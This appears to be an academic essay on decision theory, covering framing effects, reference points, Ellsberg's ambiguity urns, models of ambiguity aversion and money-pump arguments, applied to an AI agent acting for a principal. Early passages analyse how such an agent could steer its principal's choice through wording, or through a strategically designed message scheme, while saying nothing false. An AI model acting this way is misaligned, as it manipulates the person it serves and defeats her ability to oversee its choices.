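Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, showed how much phrasing can matter. They asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Under one programme, 200 people would be saved. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that all 600 would be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody would. The first programme was chosen by 72% of respondents.

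Another 155 people read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people would have answered differently under the other wording.

The 1992 parameters predict the reversal. If we set the value of saving 600 people at 1, saving 200 for sure is worth 0.38 and the gamble is worth 0.34. If we set the value of losing 600 people at −1, losing 400 for sure is worth −0.70 and the gamble is worth −0.56.

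The wording about survivors doesn't mention the other 400 people, so somebody who took it to mean "at least 200" would have a good reason to choose the first programme. The questions about receiving 1,000 or 2,000 have no such gap, so misreading can't fully explain framing effects.

Suppose the principal is a health minister who would answer as most people did, and she asks the agent to set out her options. She chooses the first programme if it describes survivors and the second if it describes deaths. The agent can therefore determine which programme she prefers without telling her anything false. It can then carry out her choice and accurately report that it did what she wanted. An instruction to satisfy her preferences doesn't prevent this, because she has no preference between the programmes until she reads the agent's description.

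Tversky and Kahneman cite the economist Richard Thaler's observation that lobbyists for credit-card companies wanted shops to call the price difference between cash and card a cash discount instead of a card surcharge. The lobbyists understood that customers mind a surcharge more than missing a discount of the same size.

### A separate obstacle from independence

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper lists two assumptions that economists usually make together. One is that people average utilities by probability, which requires independence. The other, which the paper calls asset integration, is that people evaluate a gamble by the total wealth it would leave them with. A principal can violate either assumption and satisfy the other.

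A principal who squares probabilities and values final wealth linearly can make the Allais choices, which violate independence. But she prefers 1,500 for sure to an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, which is worth 1,250 to her, whether the agent describes the outcomes as gains or losses.

Another principal weights every chance by its exact probability, but values gains and losses with the exponent of 0.88. Winning 500 is worth 54% as much to her as winning 1,000, so she prefers a sure 500 to an even chance of 1,000. Losing 500 is 54% as bad as losing 1,000, so she prefers an even chance of losing 1,000 to a sure loss of 500. As long as her reference point stays fixed, $v$ is a vNM utility for changes in her wealth, and she satisfies independence. She makes the Allais choices only if her reference point moves between the two decisions, for instance because she starts to think of the sure million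 as already hers.

An agent acting for the first principal has to measure her probability weighting function. An agent acting for the second has to know her reference point, the outcome she counts as neither a gain nor a loss, and measuring probability weights would not help to find it.

*Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) studies how an informant can influence people whose utility is not linear in their beliefs, including those described by cumulative prospect theory. In one example, there are four equally likely possibilities, and a person will act only if she is at least two-thirds sure of a particular one of the first three. An informant who knows the truth names the true possibility if it is among those three, and otherwise names one of the three at random. Whichever he names, she is 75% sure of it, so she always acts, even though she knows how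 he picks his messages and would not have acted without one.

An expected-utility maximizer who would act after every possible message would also act without a message, by the same reasoning as Savage's businessman. The informant's method therefore works only on someone whose preferences are not linear in probability, and it needs no reference point. An agent could use it on the principal without any tricks of wording.

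### Which reference point could an agent defend?

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the reference point is usually a state to which a person has adapted, though it may also come from social norms, expectations or a level of aspiration. They give the example of a man who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. He may see the possible outcomes as winning $140 or losing $10 if he measures from what he has now, or as breaking even or finishing $150 down if he measures from what he had that morning.

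If the horse has a 5% chance of winning, the bet loses $2.50 on average. If he measures outcomes from what he has now, the 1992 parameters give the bet a value of about −4, so he should refuse it. If he measures them from what he had that morning, the same parameters make the bet more attractive than going home with a sure loss of $140. An agent betting for him would have to choose one of these reference points, and his preferences can't settle the choice because they depend on it.

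The reference point suggested by the latest wording is the hardest to defend, because the wording may be accidental and may have come from the agent itself. The principal's expectations and aspirations matter more to her, but an agent that makes forecasts for her can shift those too. Her current wealth is easier to check, but if the agent updates it after every result, the reference point moves with each win or loss.

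For decisions about money, a reasonable reference point is the principal's wealth when she gives the agent its task, kept fixed until the task ends. The agent can look this up, can't change it by rephrasing the decision, and can tell her about it in advance. But it may not be her true reference point. For example, a man who has lost money at the races may spend the afternoon trying to break even. If he gives the agent its task just before the last race, the agent will measure gains and losses from his wealth at that moment, and he could fairly object that it has ignored what he cares about.

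The disease problem has no such default. Every death is a loss if we count from the present, when nobody has died, and every survivor is a gain if we count from the expected 600 deaths. An agent could show the minister both descriptions together. Tversky and Kahneman say that people want their preferences not to depend on the frame but are often unsure how to resolve a conflict once they notice it. She may still not know which programme she prefers, but she will know that the wording was affecting her.

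Seeing the combined outcomes of two decisions sometimes settles which choices are better. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions at once, and 73% chose a sure gain of $240 in one and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 in the other. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one. In this case an agent can safely combine the decisions, since everyone agrees which combination is better once they see both.

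### Do losses feel that bad?

One could also choose the reference point by asking what the principal will feel. Tversky and Kahneman note that, on the ordinary view of rationality, a person's preferences should predict her later satisfaction or displeasure, and they suggest using the frame that best matches her experience. Loss aversion is sensible if losing £100 will feel more than twice as bad to her as winning £100 would feel good. If she overestimates how bad the loss would feel, her loss aversion leads her to turn down good bets.

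We can't tell from people's choices which is true, because a person who fears a loss refuses the bet whether or not her fear is accurate. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1981 that losing a sum is generally more unpleasant than winning it is pleasant, and cited people's reluctance to accept fair bets, but that reluctance is what we are trying to explain. The 1992 estimate of 2.25 is no better as evidence about feelings, since the students whose choices it was based on never lost any money. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to ask people how they expect to feel about a loss, let some of them lose, and then ask those people how they feel.

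An agent with access to its principal's accounts could make that comparison for her, but how it reported the results might affect the answer. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people may react less strongly to an occasional loss if they think of their overall wealth. An agent that showed her only the yearly total might find that losses hardly bothered her, while one that sent an alert after every fall in price might find that they hurt a great deal. Both could be right about how she felt. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that adopting a frame is "an ethically significant act" when it changes the experience as well as the choice.

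## Ellsberg's urns: a utility without a single probability

All the lotteries so far had stated probabilities, but nobody can tell a principal the exact chance that a new drug will suit her or that a start-up will survive. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that reasonable people treat such cases differently from bets on dice, in a way that no assignment of probabilities can capture.

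His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that the principal doesn't know. She will draw one ball at random. First she chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow:

| | red (30 balls) | black | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
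| bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

According to Ellsberg, people very often bet on red in the first decision and on black or yellow in the second. Both times, they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. The other bets have unknown chances, anywhere from 0 to 2/3 for black and from 1/3 to 1 for red or yellow. Ellsberg called this lack of reliable information about probabilities "ambiguity", and economists call the preference for the known chance "ambiguity aversion". A smaller group makes the opposite choice both times.

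### Why no probability fits

Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be the principal's probabilities for the three colours. If she maximizes expected utility, betting on red rather than black means that

$$r\,u(100) + (1-r)\,u(0) > b\,u(100) + (1-b)\,u(0),$$

which simplifies to $r > b$, provided that she prefers $100 to nothing. By the same steps, betting on black or yellow rather than red or yellow means that

$$b + y > r + y,$$

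and therefore $b > r$.

The proof doesn't use the fact that a third of the balls are red, and it assumes only that her utility increases with money. The Allais choices imply contradictory inequalities for the utility of the middle prize, but Ellsberg's bets have only two prizes, so the utilities cancel. Her choices violate the other half of expected utility, the assumption that she has a probability for each event.

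An increasing weighting function $w$ doesn't remove the contradiction, because $w(r) > w(b)$ still requires $r > b$, and $w(b+y) > w(r+y)$ still requires $b > r$. Like the Allais choices, these choices violate the sure-thing principle, since yellow pays the same under either option in each decision. But a theory that explains the Allais choices by distorting known probabilities can't explain these, because the separate probabilities of black and yellow are unknown.

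Ellsberg's other example has two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for either colour they would rather draw from the first. If we inferred their probabilities from these bets, red and black in the second urn would each have a probability below one half. The choices of Ellsberg's respondents contradict the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921 and expected a person facing such an urn to act as if the chances were equal.

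Assuming the worst result doesn't explain these choices either. Each of these bets can pay $100 or nothing, so someone who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent between them. A better model has to use what the principal does know about the urn.

### Maxmin: the least favourable probability

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the most influential model of this kind, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The principal has a set of probability distributions instead of one. She calculates the expected utility of each bet under every distribution, values the bet at the lowest figure, and chooses the bet with the highest value.

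Suppose she considers every composition of the urn possible, so that $b$ can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and $y$ is $2/3 - b$. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of $100 at 1, so that the expected utility of each bet is its chance of winning:

| | chance of winning | lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | $b$ | 0 (no black balls) |
| red or yellow | $1 - b$ | 1/3 (no yellow balls) |
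| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

She prefers a bet on red to a bet on black because their lowest probabilities of winning are 1/3 and 0, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow because theirs are 2/3 and 1/3. The least favourable urn for a bet on black contains no black balls, while the least favourable urn for a bet on red or yellow contains 60 black balls. The rule avoids the contradiction because she evaluates these two bets with different probabilities.

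She would make the same choices with a narrower set, such as the values of $b$ from 1/4 to 5/12, because black is then worth 1/4 and red or yellow is worth 7/12. Any set containing values of $b$ both below and above 1/3 produces Ellsberg's pattern.

But she may not have ruled out the compositions outside the narrow set. Ellsberg proposed a different rule, under which people have a best estimate but, in the words of a summary of his paper, act as if the worst outcomes were "somewhat more likely" than that estimate implies. A bet's value is a weighted average of its expected utility under the best estimate and its worst expected utility, and the weight on the first is the person's confidence in the estimate. If her best estimate for black is 1/3 and her confidence is 3/4, black is worth ¾ × 1/3 + ¼ × 0 = 1/4, and red or yellow is worth ¾ × 2/3 + ¼ × 1/3 = 7/12, the same values that the narrow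 set gave. An agent who sees only her bets cannot tell whether she has ruled out the extreme urns or considers them possible and gives them limited weight.

### The smooth model: an average with a curve in it

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) separated the two. In their model the principal assigns a probability to each possible composition of the urn. She works out a bet's expected utility under each composition, applies an increasing function $\varphi$ to the result, and then averages:

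$$V = \sum_{k} \mu_k\, \varphi(E_k),$$

where $\mu_k$ is her probability for composition $k$ and $E_k$ is the expected utility of the bet if that composition is the true one. The probabilities $\mu_k$ represent her beliefs about the urn, and the shape of $\varphi$ represents her attitude to not knowing.

Take just two compositions, one with no black balls and one with no yellow, and suppose that she thinks them equally likely. Let $\varphi$ be the square root. Then:

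| | no black balls | no yellow balls | value |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | √(1/3) | √(1/3) | 0.577 |
| black | √0 | √(2/3) | 0.408 |
| red or yellow | √1 | √(1/3) | 0.789 |
| black or yellow | √(2/3) | √(2/3) | 0.816 |

She again prefers red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second. The square root works as it did in the earlier bet on wealth, but here it applies to the chance of winning, so a fall from 1/3 to 0 hurts her more than a rise from 1/3 to 2/3 helps.

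Squaring the values shows the size of the effect. She values a bet on black the same as a known 1/6 chance of winning, although by her own beliefs its average chance of winning is 1/3. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the effect disappears and she maximizes expected utility with $b = 1/3$. If $\varphi$ curves upwards, she seeks ambiguity.

### The utility that survives

When the principal knows the composition of the urn, the maxmin rule applies to only one distribution, so she ranks bets by their expected utility under that distribution. The smooth model also has only one composition to average over, and since $\varphi$ is increasing, ranking bets by $\varphi(E)$ is the same as ranking them by $E$. In the standard versions of both models, a principal who avoids ambiguity therefore maximizes expected utility whenever the probabilities are known. She has an ordinary vNM utility and does not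 make the Allais choices.

The agent can measure this utility with a standard gamble, as long as it uses dice, coins or an urn that the principal has inspected. Ellsberg warned that nobody could derive vNM utilities from choices between gambles on ambiguous events. Suppose the agent instead uses a real standby ticket that it thinks has a 75% chance of taking the principal to Cardiff and will otherwise take her to Amsterdam. If she uses the maxmin rule and thinks the chance of Cardiff could be anywhere from 60% to 85%, she will value the ticket at 0.60. If she finds the ticket exactly as good as a weekend in Lisbon, the agent will record a utility of 0.75 for Lisbon when the right figure is 0.60.

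Even with a correct utility for every outcome, the agent needs more information to choose between red and black. She needs either her set of probabilities or the function $\varphi$ together with her beliefs about the compositions.

It can learn something about these by asking which known chance of winning $100 is as good as a bet on black, and which is as good as a bet against black (that is, on red or yellow). The maxmin principal with the narrow set answers 1/4, her lowest probability for black, and 7/12, which is one minus her highest. If she were neutral about ambiguity, her answers would add up to 1, but they fall short by 1/6, the width of her set. Her utility for money doesn't matter because only two prizes are involved.

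Two answers don't identify the model, because the principal with the square root and a maxmin principal whose probabilities for black run from 0.167 to 0.378 would both answer 0.167 and 0.622. Distinguishing them requires bets on other events or with more prizes. The distinction matters most when new information arrives.

### Do people who avoid ambiguity handle known probabilities normally?

Ellsberg put his questions to colleagues and seminar audiences, including several leading decision theorists, but did not run a controlled experiment. He reported that many of them, including Savage, violated the axioms. Later experimenters confirmed that these choices are common, but it is less clear that the people who make them have the vNM utility assumed in the standard models.

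The best-known test is by Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*. His 142 subjects could win a prize by naming the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns, every one of which held ten red and black balls:

- Urn 1 held five of each colour.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mixture.
- For urn 3, a ticket drawn from a bag numbered 0 to 10 fixed the number of red balls.
- For urn 4, a similar draw made all ten balls red or all ten black, with equal chances.

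The chance of winning is one half for urns 1, 3 and 4. Subjects stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. When the prize was 20 Canadian dollars, the average prices for urns 1 to 4 were $8.37, $6.66, $7.25 and $7.74, so the ambiguous urn, urn 2, had the lowest price.

The subjects had chosen their own colours, so suspicion of the experimenter is unlikely to explain the low price. Someone who fears a rigged urn has good reason to refuse a bet on black if another person picked the colour for her, but if she picks it herself, she has no reason to fear one colour more than the other.

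The individual answers fit the standard models poorly. Under maxmin, ambiguity-averse subjects should have given urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price and urn 2 a lower one, but only one subject did. Of the 114 who priced urns 1 and 2 differently, 113 also priced urns 1, 3 and 4, whose probabilities were known, unequally, while 22 of the 28 who were neutral about ambiguity priced those three equally. Most people who disliked the unknown urn apparently also violated expected utility's assumption that people reduce compound lotteries with known probabilities.

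Halevy sorted most of the others into two groups of 58. One group's prices fitted a version of the smooth model in which $\varphi$ applies even when the chance of each composition is known. The other group's prices fitted a theory that Uzi Segal proposed in 1987, which connects Ellsberg's urns to probability weighting. Suppose a principal squares probabilities and thinks that the unknown urn has a ¼ chance of being all red, a ½ chance of being half red and a ¼ chance of having no red. To her, these three possibilities are worth 1, ¼ and 0. She then applies her weights a second time, to the chances of the three possibilities, and values the unknown urn at (¾)² × ¼ + (¼)² × ¾ = 0.19. This is less than the 0.25 she assigns to the known urn, so she avoids ambiguity because she weights probabilities twice. If Segal's theory is right about her, she violates independence even with dice, and the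 agent won't find any vNM utility that represents her preferences.

That conclusion needs some caution, because the prices of 47 subjects fitted none of the theories exactly and Halevy assigned each of them to the closest one. The tight link between the two attitudes also depends on exact equality of prices. A subject who valued all four urns equally but whose prices varied by a few cents would count both as sensitive to ambiguity and as failing to reduce compound lotteries, so carelessness alone can put people in the same cell of the table as those who have both attitudes.

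Follow-up experiments found a looser connection. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, most ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound lotteries, and almost a quarter of those who did reduce them were not neutral. The subjects in this last group were all among the more quantitatively sophisticated. The experiment in *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) included policy makers as well as students, and most of them reduced compound lotteries correctly when the probabilities were objective and simple enough. So some people calculate correctly with known probabilities and still avoid unknown ones, as the standard models assume. An agent has to check whether its principal is one of them, and the Allais questions are a natural way to do so.

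### How stable is the attitude?

Ellsberg's bets offer gains at middling odds. When a gain is unlikely, people often prefer the ambiguous bet to the known one. For losses, they tend to avoid ambiguity when the loss is unlikely and seek it when the loss is likely. This pattern resembles the fourfold pattern for known probabilities. The maxmin rule can't reproduce it, because the lowest expected utility over a set of distributions can't exceed the expected utility under any distribution in the set.

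Other experiments cast doubt on how strong and regular ambiguity aversion is. In *How much ambiguity aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) looked for the chance of red at which each subject was indifferent between a known bet and an ambiguous one. Ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon in their data.

Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes, Framing, and Consistency*, used the same approach to compare gains with losses. Contrary to most earlier studies, they found that attitudes to ambiguity differed very little between the two, and that making the ambiguity easier to recognize had little effect. They also measured how consistent each subject's choices were, and found that about 28% of subjects were highly inconsistent and roughly the same share were highly consistent. Ambiguity aversion was about equally common in both groups, but consistent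 subjects were much more likely to be neutral, and inconsistent ones much more likely to seek ambiguity. An agent whose principal appears to seek ambiguity should therefore suspect noise before concluding that the principal prefers it, but aversion is harder to dismiss as noise.

If ambiguity causes these choices, people should make them less often when they have more information. Ellsberg reported that seeing a small sample from the unknown urn, say two red and two black balls, made people somewhat less reluctant to draw from it but left the pattern in place. In *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015) had subjects bet repeatedly on an urn of unknown composition. A test group saw the ball after each bet, while a control group could only think. Nicholls and colleagues expected violations to fall faster in the test group,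 but the statistical information did not reduce them, and the learning that did occur came from thought alone.

The working-paper version took this as evidence against models in which people maximize expected utility once the ambiguity is gone. Prospect theory does better because it lets people violate independence even when they know the probabilities. The argument assumes that subjects learned correctly from the balls they saw, but people who don't track frequencies could watch many draws and remain as uncertain as before. Either way, an agent can't assume that showing a principal some data will stop her from making Ellsberg choices.

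### Is it reasonable?

The statistician Howard Raiffa argued against Ellsberg's choices in 1961 with the following example. The principal tosses a fair coin before drawing from the 90-ball urn. Under plan A, she bets on red if the coin lands heads and on black or yellow if it lands tails. Under plan B, she bets on black after heads and on red or yellow after tails. She prefers A's bet whichever way the coin lands, so she should prefer A. But the plans are equally good, because A wins with probability ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = ½, and B wins with probability ½$b$ + ½(1 − $b$) = ½, whatever the probability $b$ of drawing black.

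A defender of Ellsberg can accept the arithmetic. Plan B contains two ambiguous bets, but any urn that is bad for one is good for the other, so the coin cancels the ambiguity. Judging the plan separately for heads and tails misses this, and it is the sure-thing reasoning that the defender rejects. Raiffa's example shows what the defender is rejecting, but it will persuade only someone who finds that reasoning more compelling than her own choices.

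Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, attack the view that Ellsberg choices are rational responses to ambiguity. They argue that anyone who accepts this view must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and an aversion to information. The urn can illustrate the aversion to information. Suppose a maxmin principal is about to bet on black or yellow when somebody offers to tell her first, for free, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, either bet wins. If it isn't, and she updates each of her distributions in the usual way, the chance of red is at least 1/3 while the chance of black may be 0, so she will switch to the bet on red or yellow. Before she hears the news, she values that bet at only 1/3 and the bet on black or yellow at 2/3, so she would pay not to be told.

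Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that such results come from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the example, hearing the news makes her worse off, by her original standards, only because of what she will choose afterwards. If she could commit to black or yellow in advance, she would have no reason to refuse the news. This explains her refusal without treating it as a mistake, but it also means that a person with these preferences sometimes needs to restrict her own later choices.

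The other objection is more troublesome for an agent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that what these models call "beliefs" has little to do with what economists usually mean by the word. As we saw with Ellsberg's rule, a maxmin set running from 1/4 to 5/12 can describe a principal who has ruled out the extreme urns or one who is merely cautious about them. An agent can correct the first principal by showing her that an extreme urn is possible, but the second already knows that it is.

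### Whose probabilities should the agent use?

Suppose the agent has counted the balls and found 25 black and 35 yellow. Red then has a 33% chance of being drawn and black 28%, while red or yellow has a 72% chance and black or yellow 67%. On her own, the principal would have bet on red and then on black or yellow. The agent should bet on red and then on red or yellow, which raises the principal's chance of winning the second bet by more than five percentage points.

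Using the agent's count doesn't override her attitude to ambiguity. She preferred black or yellow because she didn't know the urn's composition. Under the standard models, she would maximize expected utility if she did, so the agent can combine the probabilities from its count with her utility function. An agent that refused to use its count because she had expressed a preference for black or yellow would be choosing as if it knew no more than she did.

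The choice is harder when the agent knows more about the urn than she does but doesn't know its exact composition. One approach, based on the smooth model, is for the agent to replace her beliefs about the urn with its own and keep her $\varphi$. In the example with two compositions, suppose the agent has evidence that "no yellow balls" is three times as likely as "no black balls". A bet on black is then worth ¾ × √(2/3) = 0.612, more than the 0.577 for red, so the agent should bet on black. Her $\varphi$ still matters, because black has an average chance of one half on the agent's evidence but is only as good to her as a known chance of 0.375. With 36 red balls instead of 30, she would have preferred red, whereas an agent that used only its average probability would have bet on black.

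That last figure holds if there are 54 other balls and the agent has the same evidence. Red would then have a chance of 0.4. Black would have an average chance of 0.45, but she would value it the same as a known chance of only about 0.34.

The maxmin model doesn't separate information from caution, because its set of distributions reflects both. The agent can remove distributions that its evidence excludes. But if her set was already narrower than the range of possible urns, the model doesn't specify how much further the evidence should narrow it. This is a practical reason to measure $\varphi$ where possible, even though doing so takes more questions.

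The principal must also trust the agent's probabilities. She can treat an AI's 40% forecast as a known chance only if she has grounds to believe that events it forecasts at 40% happen about 40% of the time. Without a record showing this, the forecast is one more piece of ambiguous evidence, and she may reasonably give some weight to the possibility that it is wrong. The agent should give her that record with the forecast, especially if it is going to act against what she would have chosen.

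An agent's presence can also change a person's attitude to ambiguity. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed in 1995 that a bet becomes less attractive when somebody better informed is around. They also found, as Halevy notes, that people valued a bet with known odds and an ambiguous one about equally when they did not compare the two. An agent that announces how much it knows, or presents a known option beside an ambiguous one, may create some of the aversion it then measures.

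An agent that knows no more about the urn than its principal can still assign each color a single probability, for example by treating black and yellow symmetrically and giving each 1/3. By that estimate, red and black are equally good bets, and so are the two bets in the second decision, so making Ellsberg's choices for her doesn't reduce her chance of winning. A conflict arises only when the agent's estimate favors the ambiguous option. The principal with the square root would exchange a bet on black for any known chance above 1/6, which by the agent's estimate can mean giving up almost half her chance of winning. But the estimate rests on no evidence that she lacks, so the agent can't present the exchange as a mistake about the urn. If it refuses the exchange, it replaces her attitude toward ambiguity with its own.

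The agent can sometimes avoid the conflict by removing the ambiguity. If she may bet on either black or yellow, it can toss a fair coin to pick the colour. Her chance of winning is then ½$b$ + ½(2/3 − $b$) = 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, which is twice the known chance she would have accepted in place of a bet on black. Dividing an investment between two firms competing for the same contract similarly reduces ambiguity, because whatever makes one firm less likely to win makes the other more likely. Many ambiguous options have no such opposite, and for those the agent needs to know her attitude to ambiguity as well as her utility.

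## Decisions in stages: whether these attitudes can be exploited

So far the principal has made each choice in a single step. Many decisions come in stages, though, and a principal who violates independence may make a plan and later prefer to depart from it. A money pump is a series of offers that exploits this change in preference, so that she ends up paying for something she could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that such pumps show the Allais and Ellsberg choices to be irrational. Defenders of the choices mostly reply that she can avoid the loss by keeping to her plan.

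Allais's first decision can be split into two stages. With probability 0.89 the principal gets $1 million at once. Otherwise she chooses between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. If she plans to take the sure million, she has lottery A, and if she plans to gamble, she has lottery B.

At the start, the principal who squares probabilities and has utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes values planning to take the million at 1 and planning to gamble at 0.9901, so she plans to take the million. But if she reaches the second stage and considers the gamble by itself, she values it at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the million. She now wants to gamble, although her tastes are the same and nothing has happened that she didn't allow for. Between the two stages, the chance of $5 million rises from 10%, which she weights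 at 0.01, to 10/11, which she weights at 0.83.

An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities has no such conflict. She prefers the gamble both at the start (1.09 against 1) and at the second stage (1.82 against 1).

### Two pumps and three ways of choosing

Suppose the principal owns B in its two-stage form, with the gamble at the second stage. Before the draw, a dealer offers to replace the gamble with a sure million for a fee of $5,000. If her utility rises evenly over the first million, a sure $995,000 is worth 0.995 to her, so she pays. If she then reaches the second stage, the dealer offers her the gamble back for another $5,000, and she pays again. She ends up with B, as she started, but is $5,000 poorer, or $10,000 poorer if she reached the second stage.

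This pump works on a naive chooser, who picks the best available plan at each stage without asking whether she will stick to it. It works even if she knows about both offers in advance. Her best plan at the start is to accept the first offer and refuse the second, but she drops that plan when the second offer comes.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it. She sees that she would buy the gamble back, so she refuses the first offer and keeps B. But Gustafsson's pump for independence works against her. In this example, she starts with a sure million at both stages. At the second stage the dealer will let her swap the million for the gamble at no charge. She foresees that she would accept, so in effect she owns B. Before the draw, the dealer offers to withdraw the swap for $5,000. She would pay up to $9,900, so she accepts. Whatever the draw, she ends up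 with $995,000 instead of the $1 million she would have had by refusing both offers.

A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if another option looks better later.

| | owns B, dealer sells the sure million and then the gamble | owns A, dealer sells protection from a later swap |
|---|---|---|
| naive | pays one or both fees and ends with B | refuses, then swaps if she can, and ends with B |
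| sophisticated | refuses and keeps B | pays and ends with $995,000 |
| resolute | pays once and ends with $995,000 | refuses both and keeps $1 million |

The naive chooser loses for certain in the first pump, and the sophisticated chooser does in the second. The resolute chooser pays a fee in the first pump but gets something she wanted in return. The sophisticated chooser arguably does too, since her $5,000 buys protection against her own later choice, but she needs that protection only because of her own preferences.

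Some people who choose A and D would not switch in this tree. Savage said that he would take an outright gift over ten chances in eleven of a prize five times as large. Someone who shares this preference but chooses D will switch in the tree built from C and D. The first stage of that tree gives nothing with probability 0.89, and she plans to gamble if she gets past it, but when she does, she takes the sure million.

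Gustafsson has another money pump that works however she ranks the million and the gamble. The dealer will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gets C, and he offers to exchange it for D if she pays $2. If it lands tails, she gets B, and he offers to exchange it for A if she pays $2. She would accept either offer. But before the toss, she has the same chances whether she will swap or not: a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. She can see that she is going to pay $2 for no improvement in these chances, so she pays the dealer $1 to cancel both offers, though she could have kept that dollar by refusing everything.

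### What the pumps assume

The pump that catches the sophisticated chooser depends on six premises:

1. Separability: at the second stage, she ranks the remaining options as she would if they were the whole decision.
2. No free commitment: she can't bind herself to a plan except by paying the dealer.
3. Reduction of compound lotteries: at the start, she judges each plan by its overall chances, so planning to gamble is as good as B.
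4. Willingness to pay: if she prefers one option to another, she will give up some small sum to get it.
5. Foresight: she knows every offer in advance and works backwards from the last one to predict what she will do.
6. Irrationality: it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free, and preferences that lead to this in some possible situation are irrational too.

The conflict depends on the third premise. If she also works backwards through the values, replacing the gamble with its second-stage value of 1.65 before she weighs the first stage, the plan to gamble is worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65 = 1.008. This is slightly more than the sure million, so she plans to gamble and does. The conflict disappears, but she now ranks the two-stage B above A and the one-stage B below A, although both versions of B offer the same chances.

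The fourth rules out the possibility that she keeps all the same preferences but avoids the loss by never paying for anything. The last lets us infer a judgment about her preferences from the loss, and it doesn't require any dealer to exist. Gustafsson cites a finding by Arkes and colleagues (2016) that people do not let themselves be pumped continuously. He doesn't think this undermines the argument, because someone who changes her preferences to stop the losses has accepted its conclusion.

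The pump also works only against preferences that reverse when the options are mixed. Suppose a principal prefers $L$ to $M$ but is indifferent between them once each is mixed with $N$. That violates independence, but no dealer can exploit it directly. Gustafsson's solution is to make $L$ worse, but so slightly that she still prefers it to $M$. She then ranks the mixture containing the worsened $L$ below the one containing the original $L$, and therefore below the one containing $M$. This is a reversal, so the pump applies. The extra step assumes transitivity and a dominance principle, and ruling out principals who can't compare the two mixtures also requires completeness. Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, accepts a stronger form of the dominance principle, so the two sides should not disagree about this step.

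### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond published a derivation of independence that involves no dealer. *On The Independence Axiom* argues against the axiom but describes Hammond's result as the best argument for it. The derivation uses dynamic consistency, which means that at each later stage the principal still prefers what she planned at the start.

Suppose she gets to choose between $L$ and $M$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise gets $N$. By reduction, planning to choose $L$ gives her the mixture $\alpha L + (1-\alpha)N$, and planning to choose $M$ gives her $\alpha M + (1-\alpha)N$. If she is dynamically consistent, she prefers the first mixture exactly when she would prefer $L$ on reaching the choice. By separability, she would prefer $L$ there exactly when she prefers $L$ to $M$ in a decision with no first stage. Her ranking of the mixtures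 therefore matches her ranking of $L$ and $M$ whatever $N$ is, as independence requires.

Machina replied in 1989 by rejecting separability. In his view, a risk the principal has already borne can still matter after it has passed. She therefore compares whole lotteries even at the second stage of the Allais tree. Taking the million completes A and gambling completes B, and she prefers A, so she takes the million as planned. In the tree built from C and D, she compares those two lotteries and gambles. She never wants to depart from her plan, so the dealer cannot charge her for switching.

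His example of the mother with one treat makes this attractive. Before the toss, she has no preference about which child gets the treat. Once the coin lands heads, she wants Abbie to have it, because Abbie won it. If she looked only at the options still open, she would want to toss again after every toss.

Gustafsson gives the familiar answer that fairness belongs in the description of the outcome, so the mother can give the treat to Abbie while considering only what is still possible. This seems right about the mother. It also weakens Machina's case for the Allais principal, because it is hard to see what the principal would be respecting by turning down the gamble. The other 89 tickets are out of the draw, and she hasn't wronged anyone or broken a promise.

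Still, some principals may feel as Machina describes. An agent can check whether a principal does by asking her to choose between the million and the gamble, first as a separate decision and then as the second stage of each tree. If her answer doesn't depend on what she has just missed, her preferences are separable and Machina's reply to the exploitation argument doesn't apply to her.

### Keeping to the plan

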